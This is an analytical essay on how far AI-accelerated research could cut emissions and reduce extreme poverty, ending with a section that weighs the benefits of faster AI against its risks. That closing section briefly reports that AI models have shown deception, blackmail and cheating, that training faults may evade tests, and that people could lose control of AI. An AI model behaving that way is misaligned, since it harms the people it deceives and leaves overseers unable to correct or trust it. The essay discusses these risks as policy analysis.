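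5. Add separate estimates for efficiency, such as more electricity from the same wind farms.

The results differ a great deal in how much new science they need.

| Source of the saving | Billion tonnes a year by 2035 | New science needed |
|---|---|---|
| More usable electricity from solar and wind | 1.8 | None |
| Plant-based and other alternatives to meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Proteins with better taste and texture, and in the highest case much lower costs |
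| More sharing of cars | 0.4 | None |
| More electric cars | 0.2 | Cheaper batteries, for part of the saving |

New science accounts for less than a tenth of the saving in power and transport, but its share may be much larger in food. If we credit discovery with the whole food saving and with electric cars, it supplies about a third of the low estimate and three fifths of the high one. These shares are too high, because some of the change in diets comes from AI nudging shoppers. The estimated saving therefore comes mostly from better use of existing technology, plus a large but uncertain contribution from food.

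That bet is hard to assess. Alternatives to meat and dairy are projected to reach 8–14% of the market without AI, 18–33% in the ambitious case and 27–50% in the highly ambitious one. These shares follow from judgements about how much better the products will taste and how cheap they'll become, and the data behind the calculation are not public.

The power figure also looks high. Stern and colleagues assume that AI can raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. Software cannot increase the wind or sunlight, so most of this gain has to come from power that the grid cannot take today or that is lost because equipment is poorly controlled. A 20% gain is possible only if at least a sixth of potential output is now wasted, and most countries waste less than that.

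Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, where greater efficiency leads people to use more. If AI makes shared cars cheap and convenient, some passengers will switch from buses and trains, not just from other cars. Nor do they count AI's effect on polluting industries, such as helping oil companies to find and extract more oil. Other omissions make them underestimate AI's benefits, since they cover only three sectors and assume AI no better than today's.

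The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a smaller estimate. Wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could cut CO2 by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 4% of today's emissions from burning fuel. This excludes the effect of any breakthroughs. But the agency sees no momentum towards such adoption and warns that the actual effect could be marginal. Data are hard to get, many companies lack the skills, and much equipment has no digital controls. In a statement published by his employer, the LSE, Stern said that without public policy, companies may earn more by using AI to influence demand than by using it to cut emissions.

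### Two million crystals and a robot laboratory

Better batteries, solar cells and catalysts often begin with a new compound, so AI could help invent them by finding new materials. Stern and colleagues report that in 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed more than 2 million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. GNoME varies known crystals and predicts the energy of each variation. If no combination of other compounds has lower energy, the crystal should be stable and a chemist may be able to make it. DeepMind reported that about 380,000 of the structures passed this test and that other laboratories had already made 736 of them.

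Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the proposals in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and also useful. Some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use, and others were small variations on known compounds. They suggested that DeepMind had published a list of compounds rather than materials, because a material must have a use.

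A self-driving laboratory attempts the next step by having AI choose experiments that robots carry out. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixed and heated powders, measured the products with X-rays and used software to identify them. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and other chemists from Princeton and University College London re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They found that the software had often misread the patterns. It had also ignored disorder, where different elements share the same positions in a crystal, so many of the "new" compounds were probably disordered ones that were already known. The developers replied that their aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples more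 accurately.

The robots ran for 17 days and produced real samples, which is useful. Verification failed because the software that checked the predictions assumed perfectly ordered crystals, just as the predictions did, so it could not catch that mistake. Better models may well read X-ray patterns more reliably, so this part of the dispute could soon be out of date.

The number of experiments is a more lasting problem. At the A-Lab's pace, trying to make all 380,000 stable crystals would take about 300 years. A hundred such laboratories could do it in three, but to use any of the compounds in a battery, someone would still have to find out whether it conducts well, survives thousands of charges and is cheap to produce by the tonne. AI would save more time by predicting these properties, so that laboratories could skip most of the crystals, than by adding another million to test.

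### Batteries, fusion, geothermal energy and climate models

The IEA counted more than 150 significant advances in energy research in 2025, including sodium-ion batteries, more reliable geothermal drilling and the first solar cell of marketable size to reach 33% efficiency, made with perovskites, a family of crystals that can work alongside silicon. Storage, mostly batteries, accounted for 40% of energy patents in 2023. The agency's overview of the year mentions AI firms mainly as rivals for investors' money. AI may still have contributed to the advances, because engineers routinely use it without saying so, but its documented record in energy is far weaker than in mathematics.

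Batteries, geothermal energy and fusion need different kinds of progress. Batteries already have a huge market, so companies can sell small improvements quickly, and AI that helps find many of them would be valuable. Geothermal developers need to drill deep wells more cheaply, and they learn largely by drilling. Fusion researchers reached major milestones in 2025, but the IEA says the fuel cycle and materials are not ready for large-scale use. AI can propose alloys for a reactor wall, but researchers still have to bombard an alloy with neutrons to show that it can survive years of exposure. This limits how fast they can work, just as the slow progression of a disease limits how fast a drug trial can finish.

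AI's clearest success in climate science is weather forecasting. AI models learn from past weather to predict the next few hours, then use each prediction to make the next, up to two weeks ahead. William Collins of the University of East Anglia says in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026) that these models now compete with the best conventional ones, which solve the equations of the atmosphere. The AI models also need far less computing. The main European forecasting centre runs one alongside its conventional system.

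Climate projections are harder than weather forecasts because forecasters can check a weather model within days, but nobody can check a projection for 2080 in time to correct the model. An AI trained on past weather may also go wrong in conditions warmer than any it has seen. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office therefore suggests training AI to imitate conventional, physics-based climate models. This would make it cheaper to run thousands of projections, including for towns and regions that can't afford them today, but the AI would also reproduce the mistakes of the models it imitates.

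Google's flood forecasts give up to five days' warning in more than 80 countries, according to Stern and colleagues. Forecasts like these can reduce the harm that emissions do, though they don't cut the emissions themselves.

### The emissions from AI itself

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its later World Energy Outlook puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026)).

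The IEA's 2025 analysis put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or 0.5% of the total from burning fuel. That total rose by a similar amount, 185 million tonnes, in 2025, the IEA reports. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) presents the agency's newest forecast and shows how much these emissions depend on location. In 2030 natural gas should supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and coal nearly half in China, while renewables should supply about 70% in the European Union. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes by 2035. Stern and colleagues allow for 400 million to 1.6 billion tonnes, and their highest figure is half their lowest estimate of the emissions AI could save.

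Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its emissions had risen 23% since 2020, while its energy use had risen 168%. Google reported a 12% fall in emissions from its data centres' energy in 2024, although they used 27% more electricity. Both companies subtract the clean electricity they buy under contract, so their reported emissions can fall even when a data centre's local power stations burn more gas.

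AIs doing research would account for little of this. Based on the earlier token count, matching the world's 10 million scientists would take about 625,000 H100 equivalents. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would use about 8 TWh a year and cause some 3 million tonnes of emissions. Under the least favourable assumption about tokens, emissions would be about 40 million tonnes. Bringing the invention in the example forward by one year would avoid 5 billion tonnes. Training the models would add to AI's emissions, but most of AI's electricity goes to uses other than science.

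By the IEA's figures, AI could also raise energy demand by speeding up economic growth, possibly by more than data centres do. If economies grow faster, people will buy and travel more, which the agency estimates could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also estimates in the same report that known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. Whether extra demand means extra emissions depends on how much of the energy is clean by then.

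### Cheaper technology or permission to build

Toone believes that almost nobody will pay more for a clean product. People in rich countries say they would, but they rarely do. If he is right, any climate plan that raises prices will meet resistance year after year, and clean products that cost no more than dirty ones would avoid it. Recent history supports this, as solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made since the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

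Cheap technology can also appeal to governments that have other priorities. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes how the 2026 crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for oil and gas, has led many countries to electrify for energy security. That autumn, the UN climate talks failed to agree on a target for electrification. On this view, an AI that found a way to make clean cement or steel at the usual price could achieve more than another treaty, and it would shorten both the wait for the invention and the time needed to replace older technology.

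The opposing view is that the world already has more good technology than it manages to build. The IEA says that several new grid technologies are proven but won't reach their potential unless governments change regulations that discourage their use. In 2025 it also cut its forecast for renewables in 2030 by 5% because of policy changes. Evans reports that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming, despite all the cheap solar power.

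AI companies provide some of the best evidence that money and intelligence are not enough to get a power line built quickly. The largest technology firms invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and their staff have the best access to AI. Yet slow grid connections are delaying their data centres in the United States, and some developers are building gas-fired power stations on site instead.

Both sides are right, but about different emissions. Price is the main obstacle to cleaner cement, steel and hydrogen, and AI research could make a large difference there. For electricity, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh every year to 2030. Faster growth depends more on grids and permits than on better panels. Research can sometimes avoid the need for a permit, for example through software that lets existing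 lines carry more power, so the obstacles to building shouldn't be treated as unchangeable. But a utility still has to be allowed to use the software and to profit from it.

Finance can matter as much as an invention. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. A solar farm that costs $100 million and runs for 25 years takes about $6.4 million a year to pay off if investors want a 4% return, and $12.7 million if they want 12% because they consider the country risky. Research that halved the farm's price would only bring the yearly cost at 12% down to what it already is at 4%. Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could help by judging the risks of such projects more accurately, which would lower the rate where investors are too pessimistic. Where investors are right to worry that a state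 utility won't pay its bills, a guarantee would help more than a better forecast.

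## Poverty: whether missing knowledge is the obstacle

No one can remove CO2 cheaply yet, but most countries have already nearly ended extreme poverty. Around 60% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950, according to a rough estimate in the World Bank's *Extreme Poverty*, and about 10% are today. The Bank now defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices and adjusted for price differences between countries. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, the number of people below that line fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, mostly because of economic growth in East and South Asia.

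That fall has nearly stopped. The share of people in extreme poverty is the same as in 2019, and the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that both the share and the number will be higher in 2030 if economies grow only as fast as in the past decade. If poverty had kept falling as fast as it did in 2000–13, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. By 2030, 87% of the extreme poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or war-torn countries, or both.

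More research could help poor people in three ways. It could produce things they need, such as vaccines, seeds and cheap power. It could show governments and charities which policies work. It could also make other countries richer, and some of that growth could spread to theirs.

### Products for poor people

Scientists created RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine to reach general use, in 1987. The European medicines regulator gave it a favourable opinion 28 years later, in 2015, after a large trial in which four doses prevented about a third of cases over four years. Pilot programmes began in 2019 because the World Health Organization wanted to know whether African clinics could deliver four doses to each child. The WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021, and Cameroon started the first routine vaccinations outside the pilots in 2024, nine years after the European regulator's opinion.

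Better science could have shortened the 28 years, but so could more money, because most of the families who need a malaria vaccine can't pay much for one. Many other diseases of poor countries get even less attention. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). This neglect is one of the best arguments for adding AI researchers, because extra researchers are less likely to repeat each other's work when few people are working on a problem. AI could also let a charity afford research that today needs a drug company's budget, though the charity would still have to pay for the trials.

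High-yielding crop varieties spread very unevenly after they were developed. Norman Borlaug joined a wheat-breeding programme in Mexico in 1944, and it released its first short, high-yielding varieties in 1962. India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed in 1966, and by 1972 its wheat harvest was about twice that of 1965. But by the late 1990s, modern crop varieties covered only about a quarter of the cropland in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about four fifths in Asia.

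Africa's delay was partly a failure of delivery, since many farmers had no credit, fertiliser or irrigation. Research was also missing, because breeders had put most of their effort into crops other than cassava, sorghum and millet, which African farmers grow widely. Rethink Priorities note that crop research still favours temperate climates, and that AI could help breeders develop tropical varieties that withstand heat and drought. Breeders have to wait for plants to grow, so AI would save time mainly by predicting which crosses are worth planting.

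Higher yields also don't always raise incomes. The blog Under Development cites a review of experiments in which agricultural advice often improved farmers' knowledge and sometimes their practices, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. This was often because farmers couldn't borrow to buy supplies or had nowhere to sell a larger harvest.

### Remedies that people don't get

The main objection to relying on new science is that much of what would help poor people is already known. Severe diarrhoea kills by dehydration, and in 1968 doctors in Dhaka showed that a drink of water, sugar and salts could replace most of the intravenous fluid that cholera patients needed. A course of the drink costs well under a dollar, yet fewer than half of the young children with diarrhoea in poor and middle-income countries get it.

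A treatment that prevents 90% of deaths among those who receive it, but reaches only 45% of patients, prevents about 40% of all deaths. Making the treatment perfect would raise that to 45%, while getting the existing one to 90% of patients would raise it to 81%. Once a good remedy exists, research on a better one adds little unless the new one is also easier to deliver, as it sometimes is. A malaria vaccine that needed one dose instead of four, or no refrigeration, would reach children whom RTS,S misses.

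Poor people also lack money, and everyone knows how to give it to them. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that ending extreme poverty would cost 0.08% of the world's annual output if governments knew exactly how far each household fell below the old line of $2.15 a day and paid exactly that. Governments don't have this information. Household surveys typically cover between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so programmes have to guess how poor each household is from things that officials can check, such as what a house is made of. If half of the households with mud floors are poor, a programme that pays all of them the same amount gives half its money to households that are not poor.

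The study used surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's poor live, to find the cheapest payment rule for reducing poverty with this sort of information. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 13% to 1% would cost $211 billion a year. That is four times the cost with perfect information, but less than a fifth of the cost of paying everyone. The estimate for the whole world is $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of output. Using the newer $3.00 poverty line raises costs by 64%, which would bring the world total to about $500 billion a year.

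This is more than twice what rich countries give in aid of all kinds, and most of it would be needed again every year until the recipients could earn more. It is still affordable, and Kharas, Faye and colleagues argue in *End of extreme poverty* (2026) that the world has chosen not to spend the money. (Faye runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people.) Governments cut aid grants for reducing poverty by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*.

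So most people living on less than $3.00 a day do not remain there for lack of a known way to raise them above that line. But not knowing a cheaper way could still make the task so expensive that governments refuse to pay for it.

### Finding out which policies work

Cash payments also illustrate the second route, because researchers had to show that they work. Many people had expected the poor to waste the money or stop working. Mexico began a large experiment with payments to poor families in 1997, and by 2025 researchers could review 72 unconditional programmes in 34 countries. Kharas and colleagues report that the payments raised consumption, income, school enrolment and children's height, and on average didn't discourage work. People tend to spend regular payments and invest lump sums.

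Building that evidence took nearly thirty years, and delivery has barely begun in the poorest countries. Few programmes there have covered a whole country for long, so nobody knows how one would affect exchange rates or politics. In one Kenyan experiment, payments equal to about 15% of the local economy hardly raised prices, but villagers can buy goods from the next village more easily than a country can from its neighbours. Kharas and colleagues propose a national trial costing $1 billion a year for five years. AI could design such a trial and analyse the results in an afternoon, but running it would still take five years.

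AI could help more with finding the poor. Perfect information would save three quarters of the $211 billion, or almost $160 billion a year. Nobody will ever have that, but even modest improvements are valuable. In the cost study, cutting the survey data by 10% raised costs by 1%, or about $2 billion a year, which is far more than the surveys cost. Satellite images can't yet replace surveys. In Togo, using them instead of household survey data made the programme 18% more expensive.

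But good advice often goes unused. *Under Development* describes an experiment in which Indian textile firms received free consulting that raised their productivity by 17%. Most firms never adopted the same practices on their own, although anyone could read about them. Managers seem to learn these practices by carrying them out with someone who already knows how. An AI adviser that stayed with a firm for months might therefore succeed where written instructions fail, so the experiment gives more reason to doubt the value of cheap information than the value of cheap consulting.

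### Whether growth elsewhere spreads

The third route has the best record. Eight East Asian economies, including Japan, grew by 5% a year between 1965 and 1990, according to *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle*, a paper from the Center for Global Development. At that rate, incomes more than triple in 25 years. The IMF reports that China's output per person then rose by over 8% a year in the 1990s. These countries sold goods to richer countries and learned to use machines and methods that others had developed, so they didn't have to invent much.

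The extreme poor have gained little from growth. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, the average person's consumption has risen by about 70% since 1990, from $13 to $22 a day, while the average extremely poor person's has risen by about 10%, from $1.80 to $1.95.

Part of this contrast follows from the definition. Anyone who passes $3.00 a day leaves the group, so the average of those who remain cannot exceed $3.00. The hundreds of millions of Chinese people who were poor in 1990 now count only in the world average. It is more worrying that growth among the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa was close to zero between 2019 and 2025. If AI makes rich countries grow faster, that alone won't help a country that sells them little.

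Economic growth from AI would at least make transfers easier to fund. If AI doubled the world's output, $500 billion in transfers would fall from nearly 0.5% of it to under 0.25%. Governments might still not pay, since the world's output has grown a great deal since 1990 and they have not funded such transfers.

### A century's progress in a decade

The most optimistic official assessment is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which holds that AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Amodei predicts a similar compressed century in biology because he expects AI to make discoveries, while the Bank expects AI to bring existing expertise to people who have never had it.

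The World Bank's examples are tools that help doctors diagnose patients, teachers plan lessons and farmers decide when to plant. Poor countries have few specialists, and the Bank wants cheap "small AI" to do some of their work through text messages and voice calls on basic phones. The background papers it lists include studies of how firms adopt technology, whether educational software helps pupils catch up, and competition between AI companies. New science plays a small part, mostly as better forecasts. The Bank's case could therefore hold even if AI never made a discovery, and doubling the pace of discovery would do little to strengthen it.

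The claim holds only if governments act quickly to provide electricity, internet connections, skills and competent institutions. These are most of what poor countries have been trying to build for decades, so the claim is weaker than it first appears. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access.

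The same announcement gives estimates of how generative AI will affect existing jobs:

| | Jobs at risk of automation | Jobs that AI could make much more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income countries | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| High-income countries | 14.2% | 18.7% |

In poorer countries, AI could improve more than three jobs for each one it threatens, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. But if AI doubled what people produce in 16.2% of jobs, and those jobs were typical of the economy, total output would rise only once, by about 16%, while a century of growth at 2% a year would multiply it by about seven. The rest of that growth would have to come from healthier and better-educated workers, new firms and better government, and those gains are much harder to estimate.

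The job losses may also come before the benefits. According to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*, which reports on research behind the Bank's work, workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, whereas many of those it could help are not. The threatened jobs include entry-level office work, which has been a way into decent employment for women and young people in particular.

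### Why AI may not repeat the mobile phone's success

The Bank points out that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. But a technology can reach a country without reaching many of its people. *Under Development* notes that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly half the population, still have no electricity after 140 years. Most of the extreme poor also don't live in the middle-income cities where ChatGPT took off.

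Mobile phones did reach them. Fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline in much of sub-Saharan Africa, and within two decades about half of the region's adults were on mobile networks. In Kenya, M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of the country's total. Under Development argues that the phone succeeded because it supplied what people were actually missing, and that AI mostly doesn't:

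- It needs other things to work. Some 60% of people in the region live within range of mobile internet and don't use it. The cheapest internet-enabled device costs the poorest fifth about 99% of a month's income.
- It makes more mistakes where it has seen little data. A skin-disease app that was right about 70% of the time on its developers' data included the correct diagnosis among its top five guesses only 17% of the time on dark skin in Uganda.
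- It helps office workers most, and in low-income countries about 57% of workers are in farming.
- It often solves the wrong problem. A model can spot a tumour, but that changes little where chemotherapy is scarce and radiotherapy machines are rare.

The first point is partly a disagreement about facts, because the Bank thinks voice calls on basic phones will be good enough, and nobody has shown yet that they are for most uses. The second point is the least likely to last, because more photographs of dark skin would improve the app, and collecting them is cheap compared with building hospitals. The last point is the strongest, but it can be taken too far. VoxDev's *The development economics of AI* (2026) points out that for a farmer who has never met an agronomist, the alternative to AI's advice is no advice.

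VoxDev also describes a deployment in India, where the courts have a backlog of fifty million cases. A group called Adalat AI built transcription software so that judges could spend less time taking notes, and the judges' first questions included how to update their web browser.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, start from what holds poor countries back and then ask whether AI would help. They take three explanations from development economics:

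- Geography, which includes disease, heat and poor soil. AI looks most promising here, because many of these are problems of missing knowledge.
- Institutions. AI can help an honest tax office to catch fraud. It can also help a dictator to watch citizens cheaply, and if machines do the work, rulers have less reason to keep the population educated and content.
- Trade and industry. Countries have usually become rich by moving workers from farms to factories, and AI could make those workers unnecessary.

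One paper's "uncomfortable conclusion" is that AI will help most clearly with geography, which may matter least for long-run growth. For example, the mobile-money service M-Pesa improved people's lives, but the evidence that it made the economy more productive is much weaker.

Rethink Priorities' analysis is persuasive about growth but shouldn't count against AI's help with disease, because a child who doesn't die of malaria has benefited even if productivity doesn't rise. Rethink Priorities also says that it doesn't focus on superintelligence, and some of the obstacles would change if AI could do the work of a skilled engineer or administrator for a few dollars a day. AI could design a power grid for a country that lacks the engineers to do it, but it couldn't stop the construction contract from going to a relative of the president.

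### Growth of 20% a year

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies AI had helped develop. He presents this as a goal rather than a forecast.

If sub-Saharan Africa's economy grew by 20% a year, it would be about 6.2 times as large after ten years. With a constant population, output per person would rise from roughly $2,000 to about $12,400, near China's level today but far below the $75,000 of the United States. The region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, however, so the figure would be closer to $9,700. The world economy is expected to grow by 2.5% in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*).

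Ending extreme poverty would take much less than the dream. The table shows how long someone on $1.95 a day, the average for the extreme poor, would take to reach $3.00 a day if their income grew as fast as their country's average.

| Growth per person per year | Income after ten years, compared with today | Years from $1.95 to $3.00 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times | 22 |
| 5% (East Asia, 1965–90) | 1.6 times | 9 |
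| 8% (China in the 1990s) | 2.2 times | 6 |
| 17% (Amodei's 20%, less population growth) | 4.8 times | 3 |

AI could do an enormous amount of good even if it fell far short of Amodei's hope. If it raised growth to East Asian rates in the countries where the poor now live, the average extremely poor person would be above the extreme poverty line within a decade. But those countries have had access to East Asia's methods all along.

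For growth of 20%, several things would have to be true at once:

- Governments and firms take AI's advice, including when it threatens people who profit from the present arrangements.
- New technologies arrive quickly, suit local conditions and cost little enough for poor people to buy.
- Investment rises enormously. If an economy needs $3 of buildings, roads and machines for every $1 of yearly output, growing by 20% means adding 60 cents of them per dollar of output each year, before replacing anything that wears out. China invested less than half of its output even at the height of its boom.
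- Peace holds in places where it often hasn't.
- The poor get a reasonable share of the gains.

The condition on investment is the hardest to meet. AI could reduce how much investment is needed by getting more out of each road and machine. Foreign investors could also supply the money, but they already demand high returns for lending to solar farms in Africa.

Amodei is less confident that AI can fix economic growth than that it can invent technologies, because an economy involves many human constraints and is very hard to predict. He is sceptical that an AI could centrally plan an economy, and thinks that governments won't and shouldn't let it. He adds that corruption and poverty worsen each other, and that people may refuse treatments that work. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented growth, and expects that those who are behind won't fully catch up, at least in the first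 few years.

His main reason for hope is that many countries have gone from poor to rich, and that greater intelligence seems to improve the decisions involved. The second point may hold for South Korea's planners, but it is less clear that it holds for countries whose rulers know which policies would help and prefer others.

### The threat to export industries

AI could also prevent poor countries from growing through export manufacturing, as East Asia did. Factories that export clothes or electronics employ many people with little schooling, and these workers and their managers become more productive with practice. Another advantage, which Rethink Priorities stresses, is that manufacturing productivity has tended to catch up with the leading countries even where institutions are weak, so a country could start before it had good courts or an honest civil service.

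Poor countries can compete in export manufacturing because their labour is cheap. Suppose a shirt needs an hour of sewing, which costs $1 in a poor country and $20 in a rich one, and shipping adds $2. The imported shirt is $17 cheaper. If a robot in the rich country can sew the shirt for $2.50, there is no reason to keep the factory abroad, and the foreign workers would have to accept 50 cents an hour to compete. Moving the robots to the poor country might keep the factory there, but the workers would still lose their jobs.

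The estimate that only 4.5% of jobs in poorer countries are at risk counts existing jobs that generative AI could do. It leaves out the sewing jobs that robots elsewhere might replace, and the factory jobs that a country such as Malawi hopes to gain.

How much AI is to blame for the narrowing route from farm work to factory work is uncertain. The route was already narrowing before AI arrived, as workers in many countries left farms for informal services instead. Robots that handle cloth also still have to become cheap, and AI that does intellectual work doesn't by itself provide them, though it might well speed up their design.

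Service exports are in more immediate danger. India grew partly by selling software and office work to rich countries, and other countries hoped to do the same. Umar Saif, a VoxDev guest, thinks AI will soon displace much of the simplest work, such as copy-editing, logo design and basic coding. Another guest was optimistic about India, because an Indian programmer with AI still costs less than an American one with the same AI.

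That holds only while the work needs a programmer. Human-level AI could do it alone, and the customer would then pay whoever owns the model and the chips. Under Development reports that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced AI. AI that would make a malaria vaccine cheaper to design could therefore also make it harder for vaccinated children to find jobs twenty years later.

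Governments can prepare for this without guessing which industry will come next. VoxDev cites Bruno Caprettini's research on threshing machines, which took winter work from English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century. The machines harmed labourers less near industrial towns, where they had other job options.

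## Weighing faster progress against the dangers it brings

AI that speeds up research would speed up dangerous research as well, and people might lose control of the AI. Building it more slowly would leave more time to prevent both, but some people would die waiting for cures that could have come sooner.

About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. AI that can do researchers' work would, by its account, give medicine hundreds of millions of superhuman researchers, compared with tens of thousands of top human ones today. On this view, a cure for cancer that would otherwise come in 2200 has a good chance of arriving within years of such AI. The writer, whose grandparents are in their nineties, thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living more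 than a few more years. The writer still wants companies to slow down, because the world could never recover from the worst outcomes.

### The main dangers

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Four of the worries matter most here:

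- People may be unable to control the AI. Models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, and some faults from training may not appear in tests. Amodei does not think that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but considers the risk real.
- Discoveries may make mass harm easier. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites research showing that a lack of laboratory skill has held back biological weapons more than a lack of materials. AI could supply some of that skill.
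- A dictator or a company that controls the most powerful AI could use it to dominate everyone else.
- The economy and technology may change faster than governments, courts and laws can adapt.

The last danger is that safeguards will fall behind if AI speeds up everything else. Drug trials, permits and regulators slow down AI's benefits, but they also protect people. Someone could release an engineered virus without approval, while a company would need a regulator's approval for a vaccine against it.

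### How much safety a year must buy

Suppose that a year's delay costs at most 55 million lives and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than this amount:

break-even reduction in risk = 55 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

A year's delay would be justified if it cut the risk from 5% to 4%, which would save 80 million lives on average, but not if it cut the risk only to 4.5%, which would save 40 million.

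Slow clinical trials don't change this calculation much. If cures reach patients ten years after human-level AI arrives, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year, though the extra deaths come ten years later.

The break-even point depends much more on what AI would achieve and who counts:

| Assumption | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even reduction, in percentage points |
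|---|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 55 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.7 |
| AI would prevent a quarter of deaths | 14 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.17 |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and the average person has 40 years left | 0.55 billion years | 320 billion years | 0.17 |
| AI ends ageing, and everyone who lives to see it gains 1,400 years | 77 billion years | 11,200 billion years | 0.7 |
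| 80 billion people in future generations also count | 55 million lives | 88 billion lives | 0.06 |
| The catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity | 55 million lives | 0.8 billion lives | 7 |

Counting life-years usually favours delay, because most people who die in a given year are old and a cure for one disease would give them only a limited number of extra years. Ending ageing cancels this effect, since an 80-year-old would then lose as many years by dying as a child would.

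The delay also has to reduce the risk, not just postpone it. To reach the break-even point in the first row, a year of safety work has to remove about 7% of the risk if the risk starts at 10%, and about 69% of it if the risk starts at 1%. People who think a catastrophe very unlikely therefore have little reason to wait, at least for the sake of people now alive.

Delaying AI also has risks. If AI would prevent a nuclear war or a natural pandemic, postponing it leaves the world exposed for longer. A 0.1% chance of such a disaster killing everyone in the extra year would raise the break-even point from 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points.

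Adding up lives saved and lost also leaves out whether people consent to the risk. One reader of Planned Obsolescence compares AI to an aeroplane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. Another replies that some passengers might accept those odds if the plane were going to a utopia, but with AI everyone has to board.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026) makes the best-known recent case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, which goes well beyond human-level AI. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

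Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left, and he assumes that successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so by this calculation people should accept any risk of extinction below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. By the same formula, adding five years would give a limit of 11%.

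The 97% figure is almost no help in deciding how fast to develop AI, because it compares developing AI with never developing it, and hardly anyone who favours slowing down wants to wait forever. A patient who would accept a 97% chance of dying in surgery to avoid certain death should still wait a month for a better surgeon.

Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to launch, assuming that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of the results without discounting future years:

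| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The longest delays to human-level AI make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is slow and a short wait is enough if it is fast.

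The best time to launch depends on the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch now, but this changes to waiting 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, because the centuries of extra life no longer count for much.

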